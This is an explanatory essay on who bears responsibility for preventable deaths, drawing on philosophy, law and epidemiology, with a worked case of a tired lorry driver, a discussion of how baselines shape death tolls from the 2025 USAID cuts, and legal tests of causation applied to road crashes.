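# Who is responsible for preventable deaths: individuals, organisations and systems

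## What it means to hold a person or a system responsible for a death

Responsibility for preventable deaths is a topic in moral philosophy, law and the social sciences. A death is preventable if an alternative that was feasible at the time would have averted or delayed it. Many deaths on roads, in hospitals, at work and from poverty are preventable, and people disagree about whom to hold responsible for them. Some blame the person who acted last, or the person who took the risk. Others blame the organisation, the rules or the social order that made the death likely.

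Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some arises because "responsible" has several meanings that people easily confuse. Nicole Vincent, in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six of them and uses the distinctions to locate common sources of dispute. Four are enough for most arguments about preventable deaths, and an invented case can show how they differ.

### One death and four senses of "responsible"

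A haulage firm sends lorries from its depot to a supermarket warehouse 560 kilometres away. At an average of 80 kilometres an hour, the drive takes seven hours. Loading takes another hour and the law requires a 45-minute break, so the whole job takes eight hours and 45 minutes. The firm allows eight hours and docks the pay of drivers who arrive late. A driver can therefore be on time only by skipping the break or speeding. One night a driver called Daniel, who has slept badly, feels his eyes closing. He passes two lay-bys where he could stop, then falls asleep at the wheel and hits a parked car, killing the woman inside. She is the fourth person in six years to die this way on the firm's runs, each time with a different driver.

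Two descriptions of that night are true. Daniel knew he was too tired to drive, kept driving and killed someone. The firm ran a schedule that its drivers could not keep safely, and someone died. Her death was probably preventable on either description, but each implies a different baseline, the alternative with which we compare what happened. In the first, Daniel stops at a lay-by, and in the second, the schedule allows 45 more minutes.

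Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused it, and they may still deserve no blame. Daniel is causally responsible for the woman's death. So, more arguably, are the planner who wrote the schedule and the warehouse clerk who fixed the delivery slot. (Showing that a schedule caused a death takes more work than showing that a lorry did.)

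To be blameworthy is to deserve moral criticism for the outcome. Daniel may be blameworthy because of the lay-bys, and so may the planner if she knew that the times did not add up. The clerk is not blameworthy, having known nothing about the route.

Liability means being open to punishment or to a duty to compensate, in law or in morality. It often follows blame, but a person can be liable without being to blame. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, gives the example of strict liability, under which a person must answer for a harm that they neither intended nor could control, as when their property accidentally damages someone else's. In road transport, legislators can also extend liability well beyond the driver. In Australia, every party in the supply chain has a duty to keep transport safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", according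 to *Driver's duty to not drive fatigued*, a guide from the National Heavy Vehicle Regulator (NHVR). These parties include the driver's employer, the operator who directs the vehicle and whoever schedules the driver's work and rest.

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to help change whatever produces the harm, and it does not depend on being to blame. Young developed the idea for sweatshops. Campaigners, she observes, rarely ask for a bad factory to close, since two more are likely to open somewhere else. They ask the companies and shoppers at the far end of the supply chain to help change how the trade works. On the same reasoning, sacking Daniel leaves the next driver with the same eight hours, and the supermarket may have a duty to accept later deliveries even if nobody there did anything wrong. (Philosophers also use "forward-looking" for the theory that blame and punishment are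 justified by their good effects on future behaviour. That is a claim about why to blame people, and Young's is about duties that remain when blame is out of place.)

So "who is responsible for her death?" can have four correct answers. *Hart on Responsibility* recounts how the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart similarly used a story about a drunken sea captain to show the different senses of "responsible".

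### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed only if they had control over what they did and knew enough about it. The legal scholar Nicola Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces these two conditions back through Hart to Aristotle.

Daniel was asleep when the lorry hit the car, so he had no control over it at that moment. This does not excuse him, because he had control earlier, at the lay-bys, and what he did then led to the crash. Philosophers call this reasoning tracing, and it also explains why being drunk does not excuse a drunk driver. The threat to Daniel's pay gave him a reason to keep going but did not take away his control, though it may reduce the blame he deserves.

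Knowledge is more complicated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes the case of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. It seems we can blame John only if he was aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might follow and what else he could have done. Philosophers dispute the details, such as whether John must have foreseen a broken arm or only that somebody would get hurt. Daniel meets the conditions on most versions, because he knew that he was driving while drowsy and that drowsy drivers hurt people, and he saw the lay-bys where he could have stopped.

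The planner is harder to judge. Suppose she never found out how long loading takes and sincerely believed that eight hours was enough. Ignorance normally excuses people, but most philosophers make an exception when the ignorance is the person's own fault. In the classic discussion of the problem, Holly Smith calls the earlier failure a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves the person ignorant later. John's might be throwing away the instruction booklet unread, and the planner's might be leaving the drivers' complaints unopened.

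This leads to a regress. If blame always requires awareness, the planner is to blame for ignoring the complaints only if she knew at the time that this was wrong and could leave her ignorant of something important. If she did not know that, we have to look for a still earlier act and ask the same question about it. Some philosophers accept the argument and conclude that far fewer people deserve blame than we ordinarily suppose. A common reply is that the awareness need not be conscious at the time, since otherwise people could avoid blame simply by not thinking about whether their conduct was wrong. This reply matters for deaths inside organisations because we can easily imagine an office where nobody ever thinks about tired drivers, and it would be odd if that alone cleared everyone there of blame.

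Systems such as schedules and freight markets seem to fail both conditions, because they have no beliefs and make no choices. The philosopher R. S. Downie, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) quotes, applied the point to groups of people as well: "Collectives do not have moral faults, since they don't make moral choices". This is less obviously true of a firm, which holds meetings, keeps records and has procedures for changing course, and some philosophers argue that such an organisation is an agent in its own right.

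### What "the system" can refer to

The strength of Downie's objection therefore depends on what "the system" means. In general, a system is a set of people, rules, equipment and incentives that together produce a regular pattern of results. This definition covers at least three things that need separate treatment.

One kind of system is an organisation that makes decisions, such as a haulage firm where some people have the authority to change the schedule. An outsider can write to the firm, sue it, and ask for the minutes of the meeting where managers discussed the last crash.

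A system can also be a set of rules that somebody designed, such as the eight-hour schedule with its pay penalty. The philosopher Sally Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, borrows an example from Alan Garfinkel. A teacher announces in advance that a class of fifty will get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an excellent exam and gets the A. The quality of her exam does not fully explain her grade, because Bob would have got the A instead if he had written a better one. However well the class does, 25 people will get Cs. The rule cannot make decisions, but somebody wrote it, and it makes sense to ask what that person expected and why nobody has changed it since.

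The remaining case is a structure that nobody designed, made up of social positions, rules and resources that limit people's options without forming an organisation that makes decisions. Suppose supermarkets buy the cheapest haulage, a firm that adds 45 minutes to every run loses its contracts, and drivers cannot afford to turn down work. Each party is responding to the others, and the result is tired drivers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* gives an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek. One person walks through a wood by the easiest route and flattens the undergrowth a little, which makes that route slightly easier for the next person. Eventually there is a path that nobody planned. Young finds the same kind of process in the clothing trade, where small subcontractors in poor countries are often close to insolvency and can say, with some truth,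 that they have little choice about the wages they pay. Most people who keep such a structure going are following rules that everyone around them accepts.

An accuser can switch between these meanings without anyone noticing. For example, someone might show that competition makes exhausted drivers likely, which is a claim about a structure, and then speak as though the industry had decided to accept four deaths, which could only be true of an organisation.

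### Individualists and structuralists

Many disputes about particular deaths stem from two opposed starting points. Individualists hold that only persons act and choose. The sociologist Max Weber made this a rule of method. He held that we should explain what states and companies do as the result of what particular people do, since only people act for reasons that an observer can understand. Critics sometimes overstate what this rule implies. Weber warned that it did not imply an individualistic system of values. Nor does it require people to be selfish, unaffected by society, or aware of what they will jointly bring about. Hayek, himself an individualist, used the example of a footpath that walkers create without intending to.

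The moral version is stronger. In 1948, H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" because it holds people guilty of what others did. Another worry is practical: if everyone blames the schedule for the woman's death, attention will shift away from the planner who wrote it and any manager who saw the complaints.

Structuralists hold that individual choices do not explain a stable rate of deaths. The classic argument is in Émile Durkheim's *Suicide* (1897), excerpted in The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive. Durkheim found that suicide rates differed considerably between societies, but the circumstances that preceded individual suicides (poverty, illness, family trouble) occurred in roughly the same proportions. He reasoned that these circumstances therefore could not explain the difference in rates, and concluded that each society has a collective force that drives a certain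 number of its members to kill themselves.

That conclusion goes too far. If every kind of trouble were twice as common in one society as in another, the mix of troubles would be the same in both, but the rate could be twice as high in the first. One can reject the collective force and still accept the smaller claim that explaining a rate is a different task from explaining a case.

Haslanger defends a similar view. She uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between a triggering cause, which explains why something happened when it did, and a structuring cause, which explains why the process led to that result rather than another. For example, Clyde stands up when he does because the Queen has just walked in. He stands, rather than clapping or taking off his hat, because he is her subject and etiquette requires him to stand. Daniel's bad night explains why he fell asleep on that particular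 run. It does not explain four deaths with four different drivers, if four is more than chance would produce.

People still make choices within a system. In another of Haslanger's examples, Lisa and Larry, who are equally able, have a baby and cannot afford childcare. Women where they live earn on average 75 per cent of what men earn, so Lisa gives up her job. Her choice is free and reasonable, and someone who knew her position could have predicted it without knowing anything about her character.

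The two sides are closer than they sound. An individualist can agree that the schedule narrowed Daniel's options, and Haslanger agrees that people in structures act freely. The hard question that remains is a moral one, because finding a structure behind a pattern of deaths does not by itself show that anyone is responsible. Ice on a mountain road can explain a pattern of crashes without anyone being to blame. Blame also requires a person or an organisation that could have changed the arrangement and knew, or should have known, what it was doing. Young's forward-looking responsibility requires only taking part in the process.

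### Why blaming one party need not excuse another

Arguments about cases like Daniel's often assume a fixed amount of blame, so that anyone who defends the driver must accuse the firm. Philosophers call this the pie fallacy. If two gunmen, acting separately, shoot the same man at the same instant, and either bullet would have killed him, each gunman is fully responsible for the murder because each has done everything a lone killer does.

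Daniel and the planner differ from the gunmen because nobody would have died that night under her schedule if he had stopped, and he might well have stopped under a better one. One reasonable view is that someone who supplies only part of what a death required is less responsible than someone who supplies all of it. But on that view, Daniel's responsibility depends on how much his own conduct contributed, not on whether the planner is guilty. Suppose the missing 45 minutes came from a software fault that nobody could have spotted. Daniel would face the same deadline, lay-bys and loss of pay, and he would be exactly as blameworthy as before, even though there would be no one else to blame.

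Learning about the firm can still change how much blame Daniel seems to deserve. If the schedule was impossible, he had worse options than it first seemed. Any reduction in his blame comes from his situation, not from a transfer of blame to the firm. Young says much the same about structures, arguing that convicting the thugs who beat garment workers does not absolve the companies that sell the clothes. Compensation is the main exception, because payments normally add up to what the victim lost, so any amount the firm pays reduces what Daniel owes.

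### The order of the questions

Judging responsibility for a death carefully requires answering several questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. Reform can often begin once the causes are clear, but punishment has to wait until nearly all the questions are answered.

1. How many of the deaths were preventable, and compared with what baseline?
2. What caused them? Four deaths in six years may be the schedule's doing, or may be what any firm with as many lorries would see.
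3. What is the system for, and do its results count as evidence of its purpose?
4. Which of the parties are agents that can deserve blame, and how does responsibility divide between an organisation and the people in it?
5. How much should one hold against the worker who made the last mistake, and do the choices of the people who died make any difference?
6. How grave is the wrong? Killing someone, letting someone die and carrying on with a practice one knows to be dangerous may not be equally bad.
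7. What should follow: blame, punishment, compensation, reform, or some mixture of them?

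## Counting preventable deaths: compared with what?

To say that a decision caused a thousand deaths is to say that a thousand more people died than would have died under some alternative. The number who would have died is called the baseline. Nobody can observe it, so it has to be estimated from an earlier year, a similar place or a model, and the choice between these often determines the answer.

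Suppose a town closes its hospital and 540 residents die in the following year. Because the population was ageing, 520 would probably have died even with the hospital open, so the closure probably caused 20 deaths. Comparing the 540 deaths with the 500 in the year before would give 40, because that comparison ignores the ageing. A campaigner argues that only 480 people would have died if the council had built a better hospital, and so attributes 60 deaths to the closure. But 40 of those 60 would have happened even if the council had kept the old hospital open.

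The campaigner's figure also depends on whether the better hospital was feasible. If the town could never have recruited the doctors to staff it, those 40 deaths were not preventable in that way.

### Galtung's definition of violence

The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung based a theory of violence on this kind of comparison in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969). He defined violence as the cause of the gap between people's potential and actual lives, "between what could have been and what is". The potential is whatever people could achieve with the knowledge and resources of their time. A death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was therefore not violence, since it was probably unavoidable, but a death from it today is, because the medical resources to prevent it exist. Galtung thought earthquake deaths did not yet count as violence but would once people knew how to avoid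 them.

Oddly, violence in Galtung's sense can increase without anyone behaving worse. When researchers find a cure for a disease, later deaths among people who cannot get the cure count as violence. Galtung saw this and accepted it. Similarly, the number of preventable deaths can rise because medicine has improved.

Galtung called violence personal when someone commits it, and structural when no one in particular does and the harm comes from the way a society distributes power and resources. For example, a husband who beats his wife commits personal violence, but when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance, the violence is structural. Galtung counted avoidable starvation as violence whether it was caused by a besieging army or by the organisation of the world economy.

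The philosopher C. A. J. Coady and others object that this use of the word merges different wrongs. A police officer who shoots a protester and a budget that leaves a district without a clinic may both shorten lives, but they differ in who acted, what anyone intended and what would stop them. Using one word for both suggests that they are a single problem with a single remedy.

Galtung widened the meaning of "violence" because he wanted to keep the ordinary idea that peace is the absence of violence, and he wanted peace to be worth having. If violence means only deliberate bodily harm, a country where the poor die young of curable diseases could count as peaceful. He also worried that an ethics concerned only with intended harm would end up "catching the small fry and letting the big fish loose".

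Coady's objection is strongest when people use the word "violence" to accuse. Galtung noted that guilt has traditionally depended on intention, whereas his definition of violence depends entirely on consequences. A finding of structural violence therefore means that a gap exists, whether or not anyone is to blame for it. The gap is worth measuring even if "violence" is a misleading name for it.

### Measuring the gap

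Two years later, Galtung and Høivik proposed a way to do this in *Structural and Direct Violence* (1971). They used years of life lost to measure both slow and quick killing. They rejected the number of deaths because people die at different ages, and they considered a child's death a greater loss than an adult's.

Let S be a person's social position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let L(S) be the life expectancy at that position. Let c be the average life expectancy the society could achieve with its existing resources. People at position S then lose c − L(S) years each.

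For example, suppose a country could give everyone 72 years. Each year 300,000 babies are born, 100,000 in each third of the social scale. The poorest third can expect to live 60 years, the middle third 68 and the richest third 72. The poorest lose 12 years each and the middle third lose four, so the total is 1.6 million years of life. A war that killed 40,000 people with 40 years left to live would destroy just as many. (If sharing resources more equally shortened the lives of the rich, we would have to subtract those years.)

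In 1976, Gernot Köhler and Norman Alcock applied the idea to the whole world by asking how many people die each year because wealth is unequal between countries. The Context Institute explains the method with figures for 1979. Life expectancy rises steeply with income per person among poor countries, then levels off. At the world's average income, it is about 70 years. So if all countries were equally rich, each would have a life expectancy of about 70, other things being equal.

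In a population P with a life expectancy of LE, roughly P/LE people die each year, so the number of extra deaths compared with a life expectancy of 70 is P/LE − P/70. India had 677 million people and a life expectancy of 52, which gives 13 million deaths a year. With a life expectancy of 70, it would have had 9.7 million, or 3.3 million fewer. Köhler and Alcock estimated 14 million extra deaths across all countries in 1965, or 23 per cent of all deaths. The Context Institute's estimate for 1979 was 11 million.

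This method divides population by life expectancy, which gives the right number of deaths only if the population is stable. India's population was young and growing, so fewer than 13 million people probably died there. The method also assumes that income causes the whole difference in life expectancy, and that the world could share out its wealth without reducing the total.

China casts further doubt on the choice of baseline. It accounted for three quarters of the fall between 1965 and 1979, because its life expectancy rose from 50 to 64 while it was still poor. So many of the deaths in the 1965 total could apparently have been prevented without making all countries equally rich.

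Official statistics on avoidable mortality are more modest. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, share a list of causes of death and count only deaths before age 75, so they leave out a 76-year-old who dies of untreated appendicitis. They call a death "preventable" if public health measures can prevent most cases of the illness or injury that caused it, as with lung cancer and road crashes. They call it "treatable" if timely health care can prevent most deaths from that cause, as with appendicitis. The implied baseline is a country where nobody under 75 dies of anything on the list. No country is close to that, so the totals are better for comparing countries than for estimating how many people a government could have saved.

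### The closure of USAID

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) used to deliver much of America's foreign aid, including HIV drugs, malaria control and emergency food. In January 2025, the Trump administration suspended most foreign aid. It later announced it would cancel 83 per cent of the agency's programmes, and in July it dismantled the agency.

Feasibility is easy to judge here because the United States had been paying for these programmes the year before. The number of deaths is much harder to establish.

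The best-known estimates come from a 2025 study in the medical journal *The Lancet*, which covered 133 countries from 2001 to 2021. The researchers sorted each country in each year into one of four bands by how much USAID spent there per person. They treated anything under $1.97 a year as no exposure, and the top band began at $7.10. They then compared death rates between the bands, adjusting for factors such as income, sanitation and health spending, and for anything about a country that stayed the same throughout.

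Age-adjusted death rates were 15 per cent lower in the top band than in the unexposed band. The researchers then set USAID's spending to zero in their model, left everything else unchanged, and got 91.8 million extra deaths over the 21 years, including 30.4 million among children under five. As a check, they ran the same model on deaths from injuries, which USAID would not be expected to affect much, and found no significant link.

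One forecast of deaths up to 2030 compared two scenarios. In the first, USAID's funding stayed at its 2023 level. In the second, it fell by 83 per cent in 2025 and to zero from 2026. The second scenario had 14.1 million more deaths (range 8.5 million to 19.7 million), about 1.8 million of them in 2025.

The two headline numbers therefore have different baselines. The 92 million compares what happened with a world in which USAID spent nothing and nobody replaced it. The 14 million compares a complete shutdown with the funding of 2023. Someone who thinks that the United States was entitled to end its aid, but should have given notice, might prefer a third baseline, in which the agency handed over its programmes gradually. The toll would then include only the deaths that came from stopping suddenly. (Whether withdrawing aid amounts to killing is a separate question.)

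### Is 92 million too many?

*Did USAID Really Save 90 Million Lives?*, an article in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, used simple arithmetic to argue that the figure was impossible. In 2001, 52.4 million people died worldwide, or 8.4 in every thousand. If that rate had held until 2021, 79 million more people would have died than actually did. USAID could hardly have saved 92 million lives if the whole world's progress had saved only 79 million. And 47 million of those 79 million were in China, where USAID spent 73 cents per person a year.

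This argument is weak because 8.4 per thousand is a crude rate, meaning deaths divided by population, with no allowance for age. Crude rates mislead when populations age. Suppose a town has 9,000 younger people, of whom five in every thousand die each year, and 1,000 older people, of whom 50 in every thousand die. That makes 95 deaths a year. Twenty years later, the town has 8,000 younger people and 2,000 older ones, and the risk of dying has fallen by a fifth in both groups. Now 112 people die each year. At the old risks, 140 would have died, so the fall in risk prevents 28 deaths a year. Yet the crude rate has risen, which makes the town look more dangerous than before.

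Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) concedes the point. If age-adjusted death rates had stayed at their 2001 level, 160 million more people would have died, twice the original figure. The share of these averted deaths credited to USAID therefore falls from more than 100 per cent to 58 per cent, which the magazine still considers absurd.

Even 160 million is not a strict upper limit, because it is based on death rates staying at their 2001 level. The *Lancet* study estimated what would have happened without USAID, and in some countries death rates might have risen. AIDS was spreading quickly in southern Africa in 2001. Drugs that stopped a rise in deaths there would have saved many lives without reducing death rates below their 2001 level.

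A better objection is that countries that receive a lot from USAID often receive a lot from other donors too, and Reason argues that the model attributed the effect of all this aid to USAID. A 2026 study by researchers from the same two institutions as the first offers some support for this. It estimated the effect of aid from all donors and found that high levels of aid were associated with 23 per cent lower mortality, compared with 15 per cent for USAID alone. Yet Reason estimates that USAID provided only about a sixth of all aid. The two percentages come from different sets of countries and are not shares of one total, but they are surprisingly close if the 15 per cent figure measures only USAID's effect.

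The result may also depend on technical choices. The essay *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts* describes a simplified version of the analysis, without the control variables. Higher USAID spending was still associated with lower mortality, but the association was no longer statistically significant with spending bands set separately for each year, or with a different statistical model. A commenter replied that leaving out the controls makes the test much weaker, so unstable results are expected. That is a fair reply. The exercise doesn't refute the study, but it suggests that the range around the 92 million (85.7 million to 98.3 million) is too narrow.

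There is better evidence that American aid saves lives, although it does not give a worldwide total. PEPFAR, the American programme against AIDS, began in 2003 and concentrated on a group of "focus countries". *The impact of official development assistance for health on health outcomes*, a review of the research, describes a study that compared them with other countries. Between 2003 and 2008, annual adult deaths fell from 8.3 to 4.1 per thousand in the focus countries and from 8.5 to 6.9 in the others. Using countries that started from a similar level as the baseline accounts for any progress that both groups shared, though the focus countries could still have differed in other ways. The study's formal estimate was of a smaller effect than the raw figures suggest, with the odds of death about 14 per cent lower in the focus countries.

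*Reason* also tried to test the forecast against real deaths. It calculated that the *Lancet* model would predict roughly 58,000 deaths in Egypt in May 2025. The United Nations reported 46,365, fewer than in May 2024. As the magazine admits, the comparison covers one month in one country, and some of the aid money may still have been reaching Egypt.

Egypt is also a poor choice for the test. USAID's spending there fell only from $200 million to $176 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. Egypt has well over 100 million people, so even the larger sum is less than $2 per person. The *Lancet* researchers treated spending this low as no exposure, and their model would therefore predict almost no change in Egypt.

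### Counting from the money

The Center for Global Development (2025) used a simpler method to estimate the deaths from American aid cuts. It multiplied the lives saved per dollar of aid by the dollars cut. On its figures, saving a life costs an average of $3,457 through health aid and $17,837 through humanitarian and food aid.

The same 2025 spending can give very different estimates of deaths depending on the baseline year. Spending in the 2025 fiscal year was $5.4 billion lower than in 2023, which implies about 510,000 deaths, and $5.1 billion lower than in 2024, which implies about a million. The smaller cut implies about twice as many deaths because health spending was unusually high in 2024. Most of the drop from that year was therefore in health aid, which saves more lives per dollar than other aid.

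If one counts new commitments instead of money paid out, the estimates become 670,000 and 1.6 million potential deaths per year, assuming the commitments do not recover.

All four figures leave out substitution, meaning what other donors and governments do to fill the gap. Nigeria's lawmakers quickly added $200 million to the health budget, but American health aid to Nigeria may have fallen by about $500 million. South Africa promised more money for HIV treatment. But many rich countries besides the United States were also cutting their aid. Substitution therefore reduced the death toll, but probably by less than half.

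In April 2026, using spending data for the whole fiscal year, the Center for Global Development concluded that deaths that year were likely to be "much lower" than it had forecast. As many as 3.7 million people may have lost their HIV drugs for a time, but by the end of the fiscal year about as many people were getting them as before. Humanitarian emergencies were a possible exception, with spending down 57 per cent in Yemen and 49 per cent in Somalia. Some of the harm may also come later, because clinics did 14 million fewer HIV tests and people who do not know they are infected do not get treatment.

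The same data are evidence against the *Lancet* forecast for 2025, which assumed an 83 per cent cut. USAID's spending fell by 23 per cent that fiscal year. Part of the difference is because the fiscal year began in October 2024, some months before the cuts. Even so, the estimate of 1.8 million deaths in 2025 is for a much deeper cut than the one that took place.

### "No one has died"

Elon Musk, who led the cost-cutting drive behind USAID's closure, and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, have both denied that the cuts killed anyone. New Lines Magazine's *The 'Zero' People Who Died After USAID Was Dismantled* quotes Musk's figure for Africa as "zero" and Rubio's statement to Congress that "No one has died". Rubio argued that other arrangements would replace the lifesaving services, which amounts to claiming that the replacement would be complete.

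The magazine looked for evidence in north-eastern Nigeria, in camps for people who had fled the Boko Haram insurgency. A woman called Bilikisu had been getting HIV drugs from a monthly mobile clinic. When it stopped coming, she tried to make her remaining tablets last by taking them weekly instead of daily. She became seriously ill late in 2025 and died on the back of a motorcycle on the way to hospital. Her husband said she would probably have lived if the clinic had kept coming. *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026) reports the deaths of three children whose parents say the loss of American-funded services played a part. One was Purity Wamboi, a 16-year-old in Kenya who had tuberculosis.

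Each of these stories also depends on a baseline, namely what would have happened to that person if the services had continued. Bilikisu's case is fairly strong because HIV drugs work well and she had been receiving them. It would be harder to show that a clinic would have saved a child from a fatal asthma attack. But one convincing case would show that the number is not zero.

We cannot work out the total from named cases, however many reporters find, because reporters look where they expect deaths. *How Many People Did DOGE Really Kill?*, published by the conservative American site The Daily Wire, accepts that the cuts killed people and that more deaths will follow, but calls it unfair to put the toll in the millions. Its reasons are that the government has restored many critical programmes and other organisations have helped to fill the gaps.

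### The newest counts

As of December 2026, there is still no observed total of deaths from the aid cuts. Representative data from humanitarian settings do not yet exist, and the Center for Global Development's *We Don't Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* calls for them. Many of the places with the worst cuts have poor death registration, and the cuts also stopped some data collection. Almost every death toll in the news is therefore a model estimate, even when it is reported as a count.

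A tracker run by Brooke Nichols at Boston University shows how easily a model's estimate can be mistaken for a count of deaths. It estimated 367,000 deaths in mid-2025, according to *BU researcher warns of 367,000 deaths from halted USAID programs*. In early 2026, Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end* reported that more than 787,000 people had "already died". By 30 July 2026 the figure had fallen to 781,343, which Reason describes as a projection for one year. Unlike a count of deaths, which falls only if someone corrects it, a model's estimate can fall when its assumptions change.

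People also confuse the scenarios in longer forecasts. The 2026 study of all donors' cuts modelled a mild and a severe reduction in aid across 93 countries. According to *Financing the transition*, the mild one would lead to 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030, with a range of 6.2 million to 12.6 million, and the severe one to 22.6 million. ISGlobal, the Barcelona institute whose researchers worked on the study, says that the mild scenario is closest to the current path. But Iraola Iribarren (2026), reporting for Euronews, gave 22.6 million, more than double the mild figure, as the number who would die if current cuts continued.

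The newest journal forecast, *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* (Barreix Sibils, Anderle and colleagues, October 2026), projects more than 7.9 million extra deaths by 2030 if current trends in aid continue. This figure covers only 59 countries and starts in 2026, so the drop from the earlier estimate of 9.4 million does not mean that the outlook has improved. The method is very similar to that of the 2025 *Lancet* study, so it shares many of that study's weaknesses.

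In late November 2026, *USAID Cuts May Lead to Deaths of Over 3 Million Children* (Prager, 2026) gave a figure for deaths by the time President Trump leaves office. This may not be a new estimate, because the 2025 *Lancet* forecasts of deaths among under-fives from 2025 to 2028 add up to 3.09 million. Those forecasts assumed that USAID's funding would fall to nothing in 2026.

A first-year toll in the hundreds of thousands is plausible, though it could be lower. The toll is not zero, and it is very probably below 1.8 million. The toll by 2030 depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet, including how much money Congress provides and whether the administration spends it.

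### Checking a claim about lives lost

The same questions apply to any such claim, including estimates of deaths from lack of health insurance in the United States.

- **What is the baseline?** If the number comes from comparing two years, try a different starting year. If it comes from comparing death rates, check that someone has adjusted them for age.
- **Was the baseline feasible?** Somebody must have been able to bring it about with the knowledge and money available at the time. Last year's budget is usually easier to defend than an equal world.
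- **Would others have stepped in?** An estimate that ignores substitution is most reliable for the first few months after a sudden cut, before anyone has had time to respond.
- **Did anyone observe the deaths?** If a model produced them, find out what cut it assumed and whether that cut took place.
- **Is the unit deaths or years of life?** Preventing the death of a two-year-old and preventing that of an 80-year-old each count as one life saved, but the child may gain 70 years and the older person five.

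## Showing that a system caused deaths: the example of roads

Drivers make mistakes just before most crashes, but a mistake that kills someone on one road may only dent a car on another. To decide whether the driver or the road caused a death, we need a test for causation, and the best-developed tests come from law.

### Testing for the cause of a single death

Courts usually ask whether the victim would have died without the defendant's act. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Like an estimate of extra deaths, it compares what happened with a baseline, but it does so for one person. The woman in the parked car would have lived if Daniel had not decided to drive past the lay-bys, so his decision was a cause of her death. The schedule was also a cause if Daniel would have stopped to rest had it allowed him 45 more minutes.

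It can be hard to show what caused a death, especially when the complaint is that a safety measure was missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the case of a defendant who destroyed a life preserver on a tug. A crewman later fell overboard and drowned. The life preserver might have saved him, but only if someone had thought to throw it and had thrown it in time and far enough.

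The but-for test fails altogether when two causes would each have been enough. For example, two people might separately start fires that merge and burn down a house. If either fire alone would have destroyed the house, preventing just one of them would not have saved it, so on the but-for test neither fire caused the loss. Courts reject this conclusion and hold both people liable.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a better test from the work of John Stuart Mill. Something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS), meaning a group of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. The first fire, the dry timber and the wind were together enough to burn the house, but the timber and the wind would not have been enough without the fire, so the first fire was a cause. The second fire belongs to a similar set, so it was a cause too. If it had arrived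 after the house had burned down, it would not have been a cause, because a sufficient set must include a house that is still standing. *Causation* (2016), by Wright and Puppe, treats the but-for test as a special case that works only when there is no duplication of this kind.

Courts are less willing to blame both parties when the duplicated faults are failures to act. Suppose a garage forgets to repair a lorry's brakes, and the driver, who is looking at his phone, never presses the pedal. Repairing the brakes alone would not have saved the victim, and neither would pressing the pedal alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts usually hold neither party liable in such cases. This makes it harder to hold organisations to account, since their faults are often failures to act.

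The NESS test also shows that every death has many causes. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use the example of a light switch. A light needs a power supply, sound wiring and a working bulb as well as a flipped switch, but we think of the switch as the cause because we see the light come on when someone flips it. Wright and Puppe find the same observation in the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who noted that people tend to call the last change "the cause" when the real cause is the whole set of conditions. In a crash, the last change is usually something the driver did.

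### Why causal shares need not add up to 100 per cent

Because deaths have several causes, the percentages due to each cause can overlap. Consider a road where the number of deaths per year depends on two faults:

| | Attentive drivers | Distracted drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Good design | 1 | 2 |
| Bad design | 3 | 10 |

Ten people currently die on the road, which has both faults. Removing only the distraction would prevent seven deaths (70 per cent) and leave three. Removing only the bad design would prevent eight (80 per cent) and leave two. These shares add up to 150 per cent, but removing both faults would prevent only nine deaths, because one would happen anyway.

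Distraction alone adds one death to the one that happens anyway, and bad design alone adds two. The other six happen only when the faults occur together, and fixing either fault prevents all six. Adding seven to eight counts those six deaths twice. (This assumes that neither fault ever saves anyone.)

A police officer could therefore truthfully say that distraction causes 70 per cent of the deaths, and an engineer could truthfully say that bad design causes 80 per cent. Even if distraction causes 70 per cent of the deaths, the engineer could prevent more than 30 per cent of them.

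Shares can also add up to less than 100 per cent. If either fault alone were enough to produce ten deaths a year, fixing one would prevent none, and fixing both would still prevent nine. This is like the example of the two fires. A trial of either reform alone would wrongly suggest that it was useless.

A road authority with a limited budget needs to know how many deaths each reform would prevent and what it would cost, given what the authority has already done. For example, once the road is well designed, eliminating distraction prevents only one more death a year. The authority does not need the formal methods that exist for dividing the six shared deaths between the two faults.

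### Causes of cases and causes of rates

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that "why did this person fall ill?" and "why does this population have so much illness?" are different questions and often have different answers. He pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing people with and without lung cancer would suggest that the disease was genetic. Everyone would have been exposed, so only differences in susceptibility would separate the sick from the healthy. Researchers would have to look at another population, or at the same one before it started smoking, to discover what smoking did.

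Comparing individual drivers often cannot show the effect of road design. In a country where no rural road has a central barrier, a comparison of drivers who crash with drivers who do not will show that the young, the drunk and the tired crash more, but it cannot show the effect of the missing barriers, because they are missing for every driver.

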